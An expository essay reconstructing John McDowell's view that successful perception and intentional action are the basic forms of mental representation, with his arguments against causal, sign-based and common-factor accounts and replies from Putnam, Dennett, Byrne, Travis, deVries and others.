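# McDowell on perception, action and competently inhabiting an environment

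## What it means to call perception and action basic

John McDowell is a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh who has written on language, ethics, knowledge and the mind. Much of his work on the mind concerns how a thought, an experience or a plan can be about something in the world, such as a cat or a street. Philosophers call this intentionality, or mental representation. McDowell starts from the whole animal, which perceives its surroundings and acts in them, whereas many philosophers and cognitive scientists start from items inside the thinker and ask what connects them with things outside. He has never set this position out as a single named theory, so the claim that perception and action are the basic forms of mental representation is a reconstruction from papers, lectures and a book that appeared over about twenty years.

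A woman on her way to the window, for example, sees a cat asleep on a chair and walks round it. She has taken in a fact about the room and acted in light of it.

### Two orders of explanation

The familiar account of this case begins inside her head. Light from the cat forms an image on each retina, and a retinal image fits more than one arrangement of things outside. Noë and Thompson (2002), in the anthology *Vision and Mind*, give the example that an image of a table may not show whether the table is large and far away or small and nearby. On the view they call orthodox, the brain therefore builds a representation of the surroundings from what the receptors supply. The woman ends up in an inner state that represents a cat on a chair. She could be in such a state with no cat in the room, for instance while dreaming, so the state alone does not amount to seeing. On the usual version of the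 account, it counts as seeing because the cat caused it in the right way.

Action is treated in a parallel way, and McDowell (2011), in *Some Remarks on Intention in Action*, uses John Searle's account as his example. On that account, the woman's plan to walk round the chair is a prior intention, and its object is an action. When the time comes to act, the plan produces further mental items, which Searle calls intentions in action. Their objects are the movements her legs must make, and they cause those movements. Her walk is then made up of the intentions in action and the leg movements they cause.

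A causal account explains perception as an inner state caused in the right way by something outside, and action as a bodily movement caused in the right way by an inner state. It treats these inner states as more basic than perception and action, since one could say what they are without mentioning any actual cat that is seen or step that is taken.

McDowell reverses both explanations. On perception, *Putnam on Mind and Meaning* (McDowell 1992) compares someone who sees that something is so with someone to whom it merely looks that way. He grants that the two have something psychological in common, which is that for each it is as if she sees, say, a cat. He also grants that a person who passed from one situation to the other unawares would notice no difference. But each is in that common condition because of the state she is in, which is seeing in one case and mere seeming in the other. On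 his view, we understand the seeming through the seeing, and seeing does not consist of the common element plus favourable facts about the surroundings. He puts this cautiously, saying first that the familiar order of explanation is not compulsory and then that his own is better. His only reason at that point is that the familiar order closely resembles the old argument from illusion, which infers from the existence of convincing illusions that even good perception falls short of the things themselves. Other papers give the fuller case for putting successful perception first.

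McDowell makes the reversal for action in his 2011 lecture. When the woman sets off, her plan itself becomes an intention in action. It is still an intention to walk round the chair, and it does not produce new items aimed at her legs. McDowell thinks that asking what must be added to a plan to turn it into action treats the plan as the clear case, when it is the derivative one. He proposes to "centre our conception of intention in general on intention in action". A plan for tomorrow is then a potential action whose time has not yet come.

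The two reversals are connected, though McDowell says little about the connection. *The Content of Perceptual Experience* (1994), which Noë and Thompson reprint, is about perception, but its last sentence turns to action. McDowell writes there that if the things we see are not beyond an "input" boundary between mind and world, it is pointless to place the things we act on beyond an "output" boundary. The things we see and the things we act on may be the same, like the cat that the woman sees and takes care not to wake.

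The parallel between perception and action is imperfect, because the basic case of perception is a success, while the basic case of action is an action under way, which may still fail. If someone sees that the cat is asleep, then it is asleep. But McDowell gives the example of a pedestrian who is hit by a bus halfway across the street. She was crossing the street, and had the intention in action to cross it, though she never got across. So the claim that McDowell understands the mind through its successes is accurate for perception but a little imprecise for action, where he starts from intentions that someone is already carrying out.

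### What "basic" means

McDowell applies the word "basic" to a kind of judgement. His example in *The Content of Perceptual Experience* is "That cat is asleep", said by someone who has the cat in view. He is arguing against Daniel Dennett, who had described ordinary visual experience as a series of presentiments, like the sudden feeling that someone is looking over one's shoulder. Suppose a woman had only a presentiment of a cat, however detailed about its colour, size and position. She could judge that some cat fitting that description was asleep, but not that *that* cat was asleep, because any other cat of the same appearance in the same place would fit the description equally well. Adding a hypothesis about what caused the presentiment would not help. The judgement "That cat is asleep" needs no hypothesis to connect it with the cat, because the person making it has the cat in view.

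In the wider claim, "basic" means first in the order of understanding. One cannot explain what it is to seem to see a cat without mentioning seeing a cat, or what it is to plan a walk round a chair without mentioning walking round it.

Calling perception basic does not mean that it comes first causally. Much happens in the eye and the brain before anyone sees anything, and McDowell accepts that mental life is impossible without a working brain. He distinguishes explaining what makes something possible (an enabling explanation) from explaining what it is (a constitutive explanation). An account of nerves and muscles, for example, explains how a person is able to sign a contract, but not what a contract is. He thinks neuroscience and cognitive science give enabling explanations of how animals come to see and act. "Basic" also does not mean certain. People sometimes think they see something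 that is not there, and the reversal gives them no method for finding out when this happens.

It would also be a mistake to read the claim as a reduction, that is, as an account in physical, causal or evolutionary terms of what it is for a state to be about a cat. McDowell offers none. He gave his reasons in a lecture at Münster in 1999, which Willaschek (2000) published in *Reason and Nature*. The lecture concerns the question "How is empirical content possible?", or how thinking can be about the observable world at all. In McDowell's diagnosis, people who feel this question as a deep difficulty hold two assumptions:

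- Thinking can be about the world only if it answers to experience, so that what we see can show our thoughts to be right or wrong.
- Experiences are mere natural events, like the irritation of nerve endings, and a mere natural event cannot be a reason for or against anything.

Together these assumptions imply that no thought is about the world. Since people plainly think about cats, at least one assumption is false, and the question loses its urgency for anyone who gives that assumption up. Donald Davidson, an American philosopher whom McDowell often discusses, gave up the first, while McDowell gives up the second. He argues that human beings acquire a "second nature" when they acquire a language, and that an event can belong to nature in this sense and also be a reason. He prefers his own solution because it explains why the assumption he rejects was tempting, whereas Davidson's does not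 explain the appeal of the first.

This will satisfy a reader who is puzzled in the way McDowell describes. Someone who just wants to know which physical facts make a brain state a state about cats may accept neither assumption and still want an answer. McDowell acknowledges the limits of his case. In the 1992 paper he imagines a reader who asks what is so bad about scientism, the conviction that natural science is the final authority on what the mind is. He declines to reply because Hilary Putnam, the philosopher he is addressing, already rejects it. McDowell gives a motive for doing without a reduction, but he does not show that none could succeed.

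### Four terms

The *content* of a state or an act is how things are, or are to be, according to it. The content of the woman's experience is that a cat is asleep on the chair, and the content of her intention is to walk round it.

Descriptions at the *animal level* are about a whole creature, and descriptions at the *sub-personal level* are about its parts. For example, a woman sees a cat, while her visual system might compute the position of an edge from differences in light intensity. McDowell thinks it is valuable for scientists to describe the visual system as if it interpreted evidence, but in his view the system understands nothing. Dennett drew the distinction for persons, and McDowell extends it to other animals, with the frog as his main example.

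*Conceptual capacities*, in McDowell's use, belong to a creature that can respond to reasons as reasons. *Critical Notice*, Pietroski's (1996) review of McDowell's book *Mind and World*, illustrates the idea with Holmes and Watson. Both look at the same scene, but at first only Holmes judges that a snake killed the victim. Watson changes his mind once he sees the reasons. McDowell holds that the same capacities are already at work in experience, before the perceiver has any choice. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines go on looking unequal even to someone who has measured them and judges them equal. Pietroski reasonably asks for a fuller account of how experience brings these capacities into operation, since the thesis depends on it. McDowell makes a corresponding claim about action in *What is the content of an intention in action?*, where he treats intentional action as the exercise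 of a practical conceptual capacity.

*Disjunctivism* is the view that seeing something and merely seeming to see it are different kinds of state, even when the subject cannot tell which she is in. The name comes from the "or" in its account of experience. If it looks to someone as if there is a cat, then either she sees one or it only looks that way. Similarly, nobody can tell a perfect forgery of a banknote from a real one by looking, yet we understand the forgery as an imitation of a real banknote. We don't understand a real banknote as a forgery with the right origin.

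### The texts

The position draws on the following works.

- **1992.** *Putnam on Mind and Meaning*. Putnam had argued that the meanings of words such as "water" depend partly on the speaker's surroundings and so are not "in the head". McDowell concludes that the mind is not in the head either.
- **1994.** *The Content of Perceptual Experience*, the reply to Dennett, with the distinction between the animal and its parts.
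- **1994.** *Mind and World*, McDowell's best-known book, which grew out of his John Locke Lectures of 1991 and argues that conceptual capacities are at work in experience.
- **2007.** An exchange with Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher who held that absorbed, skilful activity does without concepts. Bergamin (2016), in *In the Beginning was the Word*, a thesis on the debate, defends a version of Dreyfus's view.
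- **2008 to 2013.** Several papers on experience. In *Avoiding the Myth of the Given* (2008) McDowell drops his earlier assumption that an experience has the kind of content a whole sentence expresses. In *Perceptual Experience: Both Relational and Contentful* (2013) he argues that an experience can have content and also be a relation to the thing seen.
- **2011.** *Some Remarks on Intention in Action*, the Amherst lecture.

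In 1992 McDowell distinguishes two things "mental representation" can mean. In his later writings he discusses content, experience and intention, and he does not appear to have devoted another paper or lecture to the phrase. In the first sense, a representation is a symbol, such as a drawing or a printed sentence. One can describe the ink without mentioning what it stands for, and Putnam had argued that only magic could make a symbol stand for something by its own nature. McDowell agrees about symbols but denies that thoughts are symbols. He calls the second sense "mental representing without representations". When it strikes someone that she hears water dripping, she is thinking of water, and it would be a different event if she were not. There is no inner mark that then has to acquire a connection with water.

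In part of their dispute, Putnam and McDowell both appeal to introspection, which does little to settle it. Putnam reported that whenever we stop the stream of thought, we catch only words, images, sensations and feelings. McDowell answers that when he pictures his wife's face, the fact that it is hers is part of what he finds. McDowell accuses Putnam of finding what his theory requires, but Putnam could accuse McDowell of the same.

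Wagner (2020), in *Mind Ain't in the Head*, reports that Putnam credited the 1992 paper with helping persuade him to extend his claim about meaning to thought and the mind. In *Naturalism Realism and Normativity*, Putnam explains McDowell's experiences as "takings in" of how the outer world is, or seems to be, and rejects the reading of them as inner signs. But he finds McDowell's claim that having such experiences depends on possessing the relevant concepts mysterious, and writes that he can no longer understand how he ever thought otherwise.

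## The argument that successful perception comes first

Between 1992 and 2008, McDowell published four arguments for putting successful perception first. They concern the nature of signs, the thoughts a person has about things in view, Hume's account of experience, and the idea of an appearance. Only the last deals directly with how seeing relates to seeming to see. The other three are arguments against pictures of the mind that rule out seeing as a basic case.

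### Thoughts and signs

McDowell's case against treating thoughts as symbols, or signs, runs as follows:

1. A sign, such as a printed word, has a nature that one can describe without mentioning what it stands for.
2. So a sign is about something only if someone reads a meaning into it.
3. If thoughts were signs in the head, someone would have to read a meaning into them too.
4. But to read a meaning into a sign is already to think about what the sign stands for.
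5. So signs in the head cannot explain how thinking comes to be about anything.

McDowell says in the 1992 paper that significance has to be read into a symbol. The claim that this reading is itself a thought is a reconstruction that follows a line of argument in Wittgenstein.

The argument's weak point is its claim that a sign needs a reader. The rings of a tree indicate its age whether or not anyone counts them. Many philosophers think brain states come to be about cats in a similar way, through regular causal connections with cats. McDowell discusses a view of this type under Colin McGinn's label "duplex". On this view, the full truth about a thought has two parts, one about a state inside the head, which nobody has to interpret, and one about how that state is related to things outside.

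McDowell offers an alternative to the duplex view rather than a refutation of it. Putnam, who could not tell beeches from elms, imagined a planet where the two words have exchanged meanings, and where a duplicate of him, equally ignorant about trees, relies on the experts there. Putnam thought it absurd to suppose that his duplicate's psychological state differed from his own. McDowell thinks their states do differ, because one man is thinking of elms and the other of beeches, and he counts that as a difference between their minds.

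McDowell suspects that people like the duplex view because it leaves a part of the mind inside the head for natural science to study, but this is a guess about their motives. Putnam, in *Réponse à John McDowell*, the French translation of his reply, also protested that he had never given priority to the inner states, and that even in the 1970s he would have rejected the view McDowell ascribed to him. So the exchange gives a convinced defender of the duplex view little reason to change her mind. The argument also isn't specific to perception, since it applies equally to a thought about tomorrow's weather.

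### Thinking of that cat

*The Content of Perceptual Experience* argues against Dennett's account of seeing. Dennett had proposed that the visual system computes information about the surroundings and stores the results in a short-term memory. A person is conscious of whatever part of this information reaches the system that controls her speech, but she has no direct knowledge of where it came from. This is why Dennett calls ordinary seeing a presentiment. When he sees pages in front of him, the thought that they are there occurs to him because his visual system has supplied it. The thought differs from a sudden hunch only in how well it fits with what comes before and after.

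McDowell objects, as in the example of the sleeping cat, that neither a description nor a hypothesis about causes can substitute for having that very cat in view. Philosophers call thoughts like "That cat is asleep" demonstrative because people express them with words like "this" and "that". McDowell takes his account of these thoughts from the Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans, whose book *The Varieties of Reference* came out in 1982.

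McDowell considers whether Dennett could enrich the presentiment to include its own cause, and thinks this would fail. Even a visual system that detects cats fairly reliably has no means of sorting its inputs by what caused them. It could add "This message was caused by the fact it reports" to every message it passed on, and the addition would be true about as often as the messages themselves. But the addition would give the person no information, and McDowell compares it to blind faith. In a note he makes a related complaint about Searle, who holds that an experience of a cat is accurate only if a cat causes that very experience. McDowell finds it mysterious how an experience could include such a condition if the mind meets the world only at an interface.

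A causal theorist has a better reply than either of these, which is that the woman's thought is about whichever cat caused her experience, even though she has no hypothesis about causes. In the same way, a photograph is of the person who stood in front of the camera, even if that person has an identical twin. McDowell's complaint about hypotheses does not apply to this reply. He would have to rely on a principle that Evans defended, that a person can think about a thing only if she knows which thing she is thinking about. A cause she knew nothing about would not give her that knowledge. The principle is plausible for cats in plain view but less so for names, since someone who has merely overheard the name "Cicero" can apparently wonder who Cicero was.

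Oddly, the argument also implies that if thinking "that cat is asleep" requires a cat, someone who hallucinates a cat and says these words has no such thought to express. McDowell accepted this in *Singular Thought and the Extent of Inner Space* (1986), where he held that people can be wrong about whether they are having such a thought. The person hallucinating may well still believe that there is a cat in front of her, which would explain why she lowers her voice.

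### From Hume to Kant

McDowell thinks Dennett's misdescription of seeing is a symptom of an older difficulty. David Hume held that experience consists of impressions, none of which is in itself an encounter with an object. Immanuel Kant accepted what followed from this and used it against Hume's starting point:

1. Suppose that no experience is by its nature an encounter with an object.
2. Then no good reasoning leads from our experiences to the knowledge of objects that we have.
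3. But we plainly have such knowledge.
4. So experiences must be, by their nature, encounters with objects.

McDowell argues that Dennett's presentiments and Hume's impressions both fall short of encounters with objects, and that Hume's pessimism applies to anything that does. He is not confusing the two. His conclusion must mean that experience is, in the basic case, an encounter with objects, since illusions show that not every experience is a successful encounter.

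Many people would dispute the claim that no good reasoning leads from experience to objects, because lasting objects seem to be the best explanation of the order in our experiences. McDowell replies that this misses Hume's point, and he says little more. One could expand his reply by arguing that someone who infers that a cat is the best explanation of her experiences must already be able to think about cats. If none of her experiences was ever a perception of a cat, the inference cannot be what gave her that ability. At most, it could support a belief she was already able to form.

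On this reading, the argument is about where the ability to think of objects comes from. That ability might instead be innate, or it might come from perceptual systems that operate without any reasoning by the perceiver, as Tyler Burge argues from perceptual psychology. If the argument is only about knowledge, reliabilists can reply differently. They hold that a belief is knowledge if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, so they can agree with Hume that no reasoning leads from impressions to objects but deny that we need any.

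### Justification and content

Alex Byrne, a philosopher at MIT, objects to the way McDowell often moves between how we know about things and how we can think about them at all. In *Mind and World*, McDowell rejects two accounts of what supports our beliefs. On one, which Sellars named the Myth of the Given, bare sensation supports beliefs without involving any concepts. On the other, coherentism, only beliefs can support beliefs, and experience merely causes some of them. McDowell says that both accounts make it a mystery how thought can have empirical content. Byrne answers in *Spin Control* (1996) that they are theories of justification, not of mental representation, so neither is meant to explain why a belief is about a dog in a manger. Davidson was a coherentist, but he explained what beliefs are about separately, by appealing to how an ideal interpreter would understand the believer.

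McDowell in effect replied to Byrne, without naming him, in the Münster lecture that Willaschek published. He says that the question of how thinking can be about the world comes before any question about knowledge, and that people who are only dimly aware of this worry mistake it for one about scepticism. So for McDowell, an account of how experience bears on belief is already part of an account of what beliefs are about.

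This explains why he treats the two questions as one, but it will not convince someone who thinks they are separate. McDowell holds that thought must answer to *experience* on the ground that the idea is intuitively appealing. Byrne thinks that Davidson has explained, at least to some extent, how a belief can be about a dog. Byrne acknowledges in a note that McDowell is not offering a theory of intentionality. He says McDowell wants a picture of the mind on which it does not seem mysterious that we perceive things and have justified beliefs about them.

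Byrne's further objection concerns concepts. McDowell thinks that if a visual experience could represent something as square to a person who lacked the concept of a square, it could not give her a reason to believe anything, because a person must be able to state her reasons, at least minimally. Byrne grants this requirement. A woman who judges that a tile is square can give her reason by saying "Because it looks square". She needs the concept to say this, and she has it, since she has just made the judgment, but it does not follow that she needed it to have the experience. Byrne's reasoning is sound, and McDowell needs some other ground for thinking that concepts are at work in experience itself. The objection does not affect the priority of successful perception, because a creature could take in facts without having concepts of them.

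### What it takes to seem to see

McDowell's argument about appearances is in *The Disjunctive Conception of Experience as Material for a Transcendental Argument*. It appeared in Portuguese as *A concepção disjuntiva da experiência como material para um argumento transcendental* (McDowell 2005) and then in English in 2006 and 2008. A transcendental argument starts from something that an opponent accepts, for instance that we have experience of a certain kind, and asks what makes it possible. Peter Strawson, an Oxford philosopher, had hoped to establish truths about the world in this way, for example that objects continue to exist when nobody perceives them. Barry Stroud objected that such arguments show at most that we have to *think* of the world like that. McDowell aims at neither conclusion. He wants to show that a certain idea must make sense:

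1. Experience at least seems to be of an objective world. It can look to someone as if there is a red cube in front of her.
2. When it looks that way, either she sees that there is a red cube in front of her, or it merely looks as if there is. In the latter case there may be nothing there, or there may be something that isn't a red cube.
3. An experience in which it merely looks that way is one that misleadingly appears to be a case of seeing.
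4. So nobody can understand what it is for it to look as if there is a red cube without understanding what it would be to see that there is one.
5. Anyone who accepts that experience seems to be of an objective world must therefore accept that the idea of directly seeing how things are makes sense.

McDowell builds this argument from material in Sellars's *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). He directs it against a sceptic who accepts that things appear to us in various ways. The sceptic argues that because a deceptive experience may be indistinguishable from a good one, even the best experience supports a belief no better than a deceptive one does. McDowell calls this the "highest common factor" conception, a term from arithmetic, because it holds that any experience supports a belief only through what good and bad experiences have in common.

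McDowell replies that the sceptic's claim that a woman's experience could be just as it is even if there were no cube in front of her is ambiguous. It may mean that she could have a deceptive experience that she would be unable to tell from her present one. McDowell accepts this, but takes it to show only that our ability to find things out by looking is fallible. The claim may also mean that she is no better placed to know about the cube now than she would be if she were deceived. This does not follow from the first reading, because if she sees the cube, the fact that it is there is available to her, as it would not be if she were deceived. Similarly, a good pianist sometimes plays wrong notes, but we do not conclude that when she plays a piece correctly she is doing the same thing as when she fails, only with better luck.

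McDowell's argument is meant to remove a reason for thinking that nobody could see how things are. In *Response to Stelios Virvidakis* (2006), he says that he never meant to prove that anyone actually does. He is not claiming that experience can seem to reveal the world only if it sometimes does, and he agrees with Virvidakis that an idea can make sense even if nothing in the world fits it. Once the reason for thinking that nobody could see how things are has been removed, ordinary ways of checking are good enough. If there seems to be water on a sunlit road and someone suggests that it is a mirage, one can go and look, or suspend judgement if that isn't possible. But if someone merely remarks that people make mistakes, it is reasonable to keep the belief at some risk of being wrong, and McDowell calls the refusal ever to run this risk a "counsel of timidity".

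Crispin Wright thinks that disjunctivism does nothing to answer the sceptic. His example is G. E. Moore's proof of an external world, which begins "Here is a hand". Wright takes this premise to rest on an experience as of a hand, which supports it only for someone already entitled to believe in an external world. He thinks a disjunction does not help, because Moore may be entitled to say that either he sees a hand or he merely seems to, but he still needs a reason to rule out the mere seeming. McDowell answers that Moore's ground is that he sees the hand, not the disjunction, and that a self-conscious person whose eyes are working can often know that she is seeing something.

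Wright, in *Comment on John McDowell's "The Disjunctive Conception of Experience"*, was not persuaded and also questioned the transcendental argument. Snowdon (2014), in *McDowell on Skepticism, Disjunctivism, and Transcendental Arguments*, likewise doubts that the argument strengthens McDowell's response to scepticism. The dispute is mostly about whether a person can know that she is seeing and not just seeming to see. McDowell could be wrong about this and still be right that we understand seeming to see in terms of seeing. Conant (2025), in *Resolute Disjunctivism*, criticises him from a more sympathetic position. McDowell had suggested that disjunctivism restates the core of Kant's objection to Descartes's conception of experience, and Conant reformulates the view to realise that ambition more fully.

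### Whether seeing and seeming share an element

The argument about appearances may show that nobody can understand seeming to see without understanding seeing. That would not rule out an ingredient common to both. Similarly, we have to know what measles is to understand a doctor who describes a rash as measles-like, but the rash may be the same skin condition in a patient who has measles and in one who doesn't.

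McDowell takes the argument from Sellars, but Sellars himself believed in a common ingredient. He thought that perception combines a conceptual response with sense impressions, which are states of the perceiver that involve no concepts. deVries (2011) defends him in *Sellars vs. McDowell on the Structure of Sensory Consciousness*. Suppose it looks to someone as if there is a red ball where there is none. Sellars explains this by positing the sense impressions that red balls normally produce. It would be very odd if people had such impressions only when they were deceived, so they must also have them when they really see a red ball. deVries adds that this does not cut us off from the world, because sense impressions help cause us to see things but are not evidence from which we infer what is there. Similarly, when someone looks into a garden through a clean window, the window helps cause her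 to see the garden, but she still sees it directly.

McDowell can accept much of this. He grants that seeing and seeming to see have something psychological in common, and he allows any number of causal steps between a cat and someone's seeing it. But he denies that sensation is a separate ingredient of experience. On his view, we form the idea of a sensation by abstraction. We start with someone who has a translucent pink cube in view, leave out the cube's place in space, and arrive at the idea of a sensation of pink. deVries compares this to analysing a movement into three perpendicular components without supposing that three separate forces are acting.

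deVries finds the account underdescribed. One after-image can be to the left of another, although neither is anywhere in physical space, and McDowell has not said whether his abstraction removes this kind of spatial order too. deVries also mentions blindsight, in which people report correctly on things in front of them without any visual consciousness of them. It is evidence that conceptual responses and sensory consciousness can come apart, which is awkward for someone who treats experience as a single thing. It is weaker evidence that the sensory consciousness in ordinary seeing also occurs in illusion.

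The charge has a physiological version. If a surgeon could stimulate a woman's optic nerves exactly as the light from a cat does, she would seem to see a cat. The same events happen in her brain when she does see one, so the same seeming should be present then too, with the cat as an addition. McDowell would answer that the mind is not an organ in which seemings occur. In the 1992 paper he writes that mental life "takes place where our lives take place". In both situations the same events happen in her brain and it is as if she sees a cat, but in one of them this is so because she sees it. This answer is consistent, but it will not persuade someone who believes that what happens in the brain settles what an experience is in itself.

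*Phenomenology without Representation* suggests that the wish for a common factor may be the main motive for thinking of experience as representation. An older theory held that in both perception and hallucination people are aware of sense-data, private objects with the colours and shapes that things appear to have. If experience represents things, seeing and hallucinating can share a content and nobody has to believe in sense-data. Byrne describes a version of the representational view on which what an experience is like depends on what it represents, which in turn depends on the subject's surroundings. A brain in a vat that exactly matched the woman's brain would then not share her experience. Someone could accept this and still think her seeings and her illusions are states of the same kind, so the dependence of experience on the world does not by itself favour disjunctivism.

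### The revision of 2008, and Travis

In *Mind and World* and the Münster lecture, McDowell held that experience has the same kind of content as judgement. Peter Geach had modelled acts of judgement on spoken sentences, and McDowell modelled experiences on acts of judgement. When a woman sees that a cat is asleep, her experience has exactly the content she would affirm if she judged that it was asleep.

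In *Avoiding the Myth of the Given* (2008), McDowell gives up two parts of this account. He no longer thinks that the content of an experience is propositional, meaning that it has the form of a complete claim, or that an experience must contain everything the perceiver can know from it without inference. For example, a birdwatcher may see at a glance that a bird is a cardinal, while a companion who has never heard of cardinals may have the same bird in view in the same way. On the revised account, the experience presents the bird with features such as its shape and position, and the birdwatcher knows it is a cardinal because she can recognise cardinals. McDowell calls having something in view in this way an "intuition", a word he takes from Kant. The content of an intuition is not yet divided up like a sentence, but it is in a form that the perceiver could put into words.

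The revision suits the example of the sleeping cat. A complete claim can be true or false, and a person under an illusion could be presented with the same claim as someone who sees the cat, but she could not have that very cat in view if no cat was there. Some readers think the change was a mistake. *Two Versions of the Conceptual Content of Experience* (2019) rejects both retractions and prefers the earlier account. *Intuitional Content or Avoiding the Myth of the Given* finds the new notion incoherent, arguing that it makes some basic empirical contents necessary and unrevisable, whereas empirical concepts must remain responsive to experience. This objection depends on whether McDowell is committed to treating those contents as unrevisable.

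Charles Travis, who has long argued with McDowell about experience, thinks McDowell should have gone further. In *The Silence of the Senses*, Travis (2004) argues that perceptual experience does not represent anything as being so. He calls the senses silent or, in J. L. Austin's word, dumb. They bring a person's surroundings into view, and it is up to her to represent things to herself as being one way or another. An experience can mislead her, but not by representing something false to her. In *Are the Senses Silent?*, Wilson (2018) identifies Travis's target as the view that visual experience consists, at least in part, in representing objects that exist independently of the perceiver.

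Travis argues from how things look. A lemon looks like a lemon, but it also looks like a good wax imitation of one. Its look therefore does not settle whether an experience of it should count as representing a lemon or a piece of wax. When we say that it looks *as if* there is a lemon on the table, we report what someone might conclude from what she sees, so this use of "looks" concerns thought and not the senses. Travis adds that it would be cheating to define "looks" as "represents to the perceiver". Looks would then have representational content by definition, but they could not enable the perceiver to recognise the content of her experience.

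McDowell conceded part of this in 2008. He agreed that visual experience brings our surroundings into view, and that what we then take to be so is a further question. But he still holds that experience has content, and in *Perceptual Experience: Both Relational and Contentful* he combines this with the idea that seeing is a relation to the thing seen. He thinks the conceptual capacities at work in a woman's having a cat in view also give her experience its content. *On McDowell's response to Travis' 'The silence of the senses'* (2017) describes a 2013 lecture in Dublin in which he disputed the passage about cheating. He could reply that a self-conscious perceiver does not have to work out the content of her experience from how things look, just as she does not have to work out what she is thinking from the words running through her head.

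Travis's view is compatible with the priority of seeing over seeming to see. If he is right, the cat is still present to the woman who sees it. But her seeing it would not be a form of mental representation, and she would represent the cat only when she went on to think something about it. In the human case, then, the claim that perception is a basic form of representation depends on McDowell's view that conceptual capacities are already at work in seeing. Putnam came to find this part of McDowell's position mysterious.

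## The argument from intentional action

McDowell ends *The Content of Perceptual Experience*, in Noë and Thompson's anthology, by rejecting an "output" boundary between mind and world as well as an "input" one. He does accept a boundary between the nervous system and everything outside it.

The remark is only half a sentence long and does not establish much by itself. A causal theorist can agree that the woman who walks round the cat has that very cat in view, and that her intention is about it. He can still hold that her intention is distinct from the movement of her legs and causes that movement. McDowell therefore needs a separate argument about action.

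### Concepts in movement

*Mind and World* sketches an argument from intentional action. In a passage that *McDowell on action and intention #1* (2017) discusses, McDowell adapts Kant's saying that thoughts without content are empty and intuitions without concepts are blind. He writes that intentions without overt activity are idle, and that limb movements without concepts are mere happenings. On his view, a person who acts intentionally exercises conceptual capacities in the movements themselves.

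McDowell thinks people resist this because they assume that a natural event cannot itself involve reason, as some also assume about experience. They therefore look for agency in inner intentions or volitions that set the body moving. He replies, as he does about experience, that human rationality is part of our animal nature.

Jensen (2008) develops the parallel at length in *Perception and Action* but warns that it may not hold, because practical and theoretical reason may work differently. They differ in at least one way, since what a woman sees can be evidence for what she believes, but her wish to cross the street is not evidence for anything. So even if only experiences with conceptual content can support beliefs, it does not follow that only movements with conceptual content can be done for reasons.

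### Crossing a street

McDowell gives a fuller account in the Amherst lecture. A woman on the kerb intends to cross when the light turns green. The light changes and she sets off. In Searle's view, her plan now begins to generate the separate intentions in action that move her legs.

Brian O'Shaughnessy, who wrote a two-volume study of the will, noticed that this leaves out the woman's intention, halfway over, to go on to the other side. Searle's intentions in action are all about her legs. Searle answered that what remains of her original plan shrinks as she advances and keeps generating intentions in action. McDowell points out that Searle must then say the same about someone who crosses on impulse. She had no plan, but she too would need a shrinking intention for the future to generate the intentions that move her legs.

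O'Shaughnessy's own account includes more intentions. The woman has one intention to cross the street, which lasts throughout the crossing. It causes a continuous series of further intentions, one for each moment, to complete the rest of the crossing. It also causes intentions to move her limbs in particular ways, for example to put a foot down carefully where the road is uneven.

McDowell keeps only the intention to cross, which becomes an intention in action when the light changes. As she walks, less of the crossing remains, so at any point she intends to do the rest. Putting her foot down carefully is the form her intention takes at that moment. Longer projects work the same way. A cook who has beaten the eggs intends to fold in the flour, because finishing the cake now requires it.

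On this account, the woman needs some ordinary abilities. She must keep track of time, so that her intention to cross when the light turns green can become an intention to cross now. McDowell compares this to how she can keep knowing that the light turned green, though she first expresses this knowledge as "The light is turning green" and later has to use the past tense. She must also keep track of how far she has walked, and be able to move her limbs as walking requires.

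McDowell recommends his picture as simpler and more natural than Searle's, and says that he is not trying to refute Searle directly. The gain in simplicity is modest, since he replaces many intentions with many shapes of one intention. His argument from skill is better. Competent walkers don't know what their hips and knees are doing at each step, so it is implausible that they intend those movements in detail. McDowell suggests that their movements are intentional only under descriptions like "moving as stepping over that obstacle requires". If Searle adopted such descriptions, he would have to mention walking or stepping to say what the woman's intentions in action are about, and these are the actions he hoped to explain by those intentions.

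### Intending as an aspect of acting

McDowell's positive account starts from O'Shaughnessy's "dual aspect" theory of the will. When an animal moves a limb at will, the whole process is bodily. O'Shaughnessy thinks the whole process is also psychological, because "willing" describes that same process, not an earlier event that triggers it. But he thinks intentions cause the willing from outside, partly because animals in general can move at will but only some have intentions.

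Despite this difference, McDowell holds that intending isn't something additional to willing, but may be a special form that willing takes in some animals. He includes "proto-rational" animals, like a cat stalking a bird. Similarly, few of the animals that make sounds talk, but talking is a way of making sounds, not a further event that causes them. On McDowell's extended version of the theory, the woman's intention in action just is her crossing the street, described in a way that brings out its psychological side.

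The extension fits the idea that reason transforms human lives although we remain natural beings, a theme that Longworth (2023), in *Review of Reason in Nature*, finds throughout a recent collection of essays on McDowell. McDowell opposes the view that a person's leg movements are in themselves just like those of an animal without reason and differ only in having rational causes.

Intentions for the future are the difficult case. McDowell holds that the woman's intention was not an action while she stood on the kerb but becomes one when she sets off. Yet it should be the same sort of thing as before, except that its time has come, which may suggest that it is still not an action. McDowell accepts that it is the same sort of thing, and this is why he calls a plan a potential action. He compares the change to a caterpillar's becoming a butterfly. He also follows Aristotle in holding that someone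 reasoning about what to do now draws her conclusion by acting, or at least by beginning to act.

Abandoned plans fit less well with the idea that an intention is a potential action. Davidson observed that someone may intend to build a squirrel house and never do anything about it. His intention was real for as long as he had it. Calling it a potential action tells us what it would have become, but not what it was in the meantime. *McDowell on action and intention #1* raises a similar worry about what sort of thing a waiting action could be, and suggests that the worry is harmless as long as we don't think of intentions as states in an inner space. McDowell says that when we talk of intentions, we are talking of an aspect of rational behaviour, either under way or anticipated. That still doesn't tell us much about an intention that is never acted on.

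The 1994 remark was about the things people act on, whereas the lecture mainly places intention in the movements of their limbs. McDowell contrasts these movements with the fall of a tree that someone has sawn through, which her intention seems to affect only from outside. In a footnote he wonders whether her intention might also be in her felling of the tree, and therefore in the tree's falling. He would need something like this to extend the argument to the things people act on, since otherwise the boundary between mind and world would only move outwards to the skin. This difference matters less for crossing a street, because any description of what the woman is doing already includes the street.

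### Action in progress

The woman can be crossing the street even if a bus hits her halfway and she never gets across, so McDowell's basic case is action in progress. G. E. M. Anscombe, whose book *Intention* (1957) is his main model, noted that the same point applies to events that aren't actions. A thing can be falling over and yet never fall over if someone catches it.

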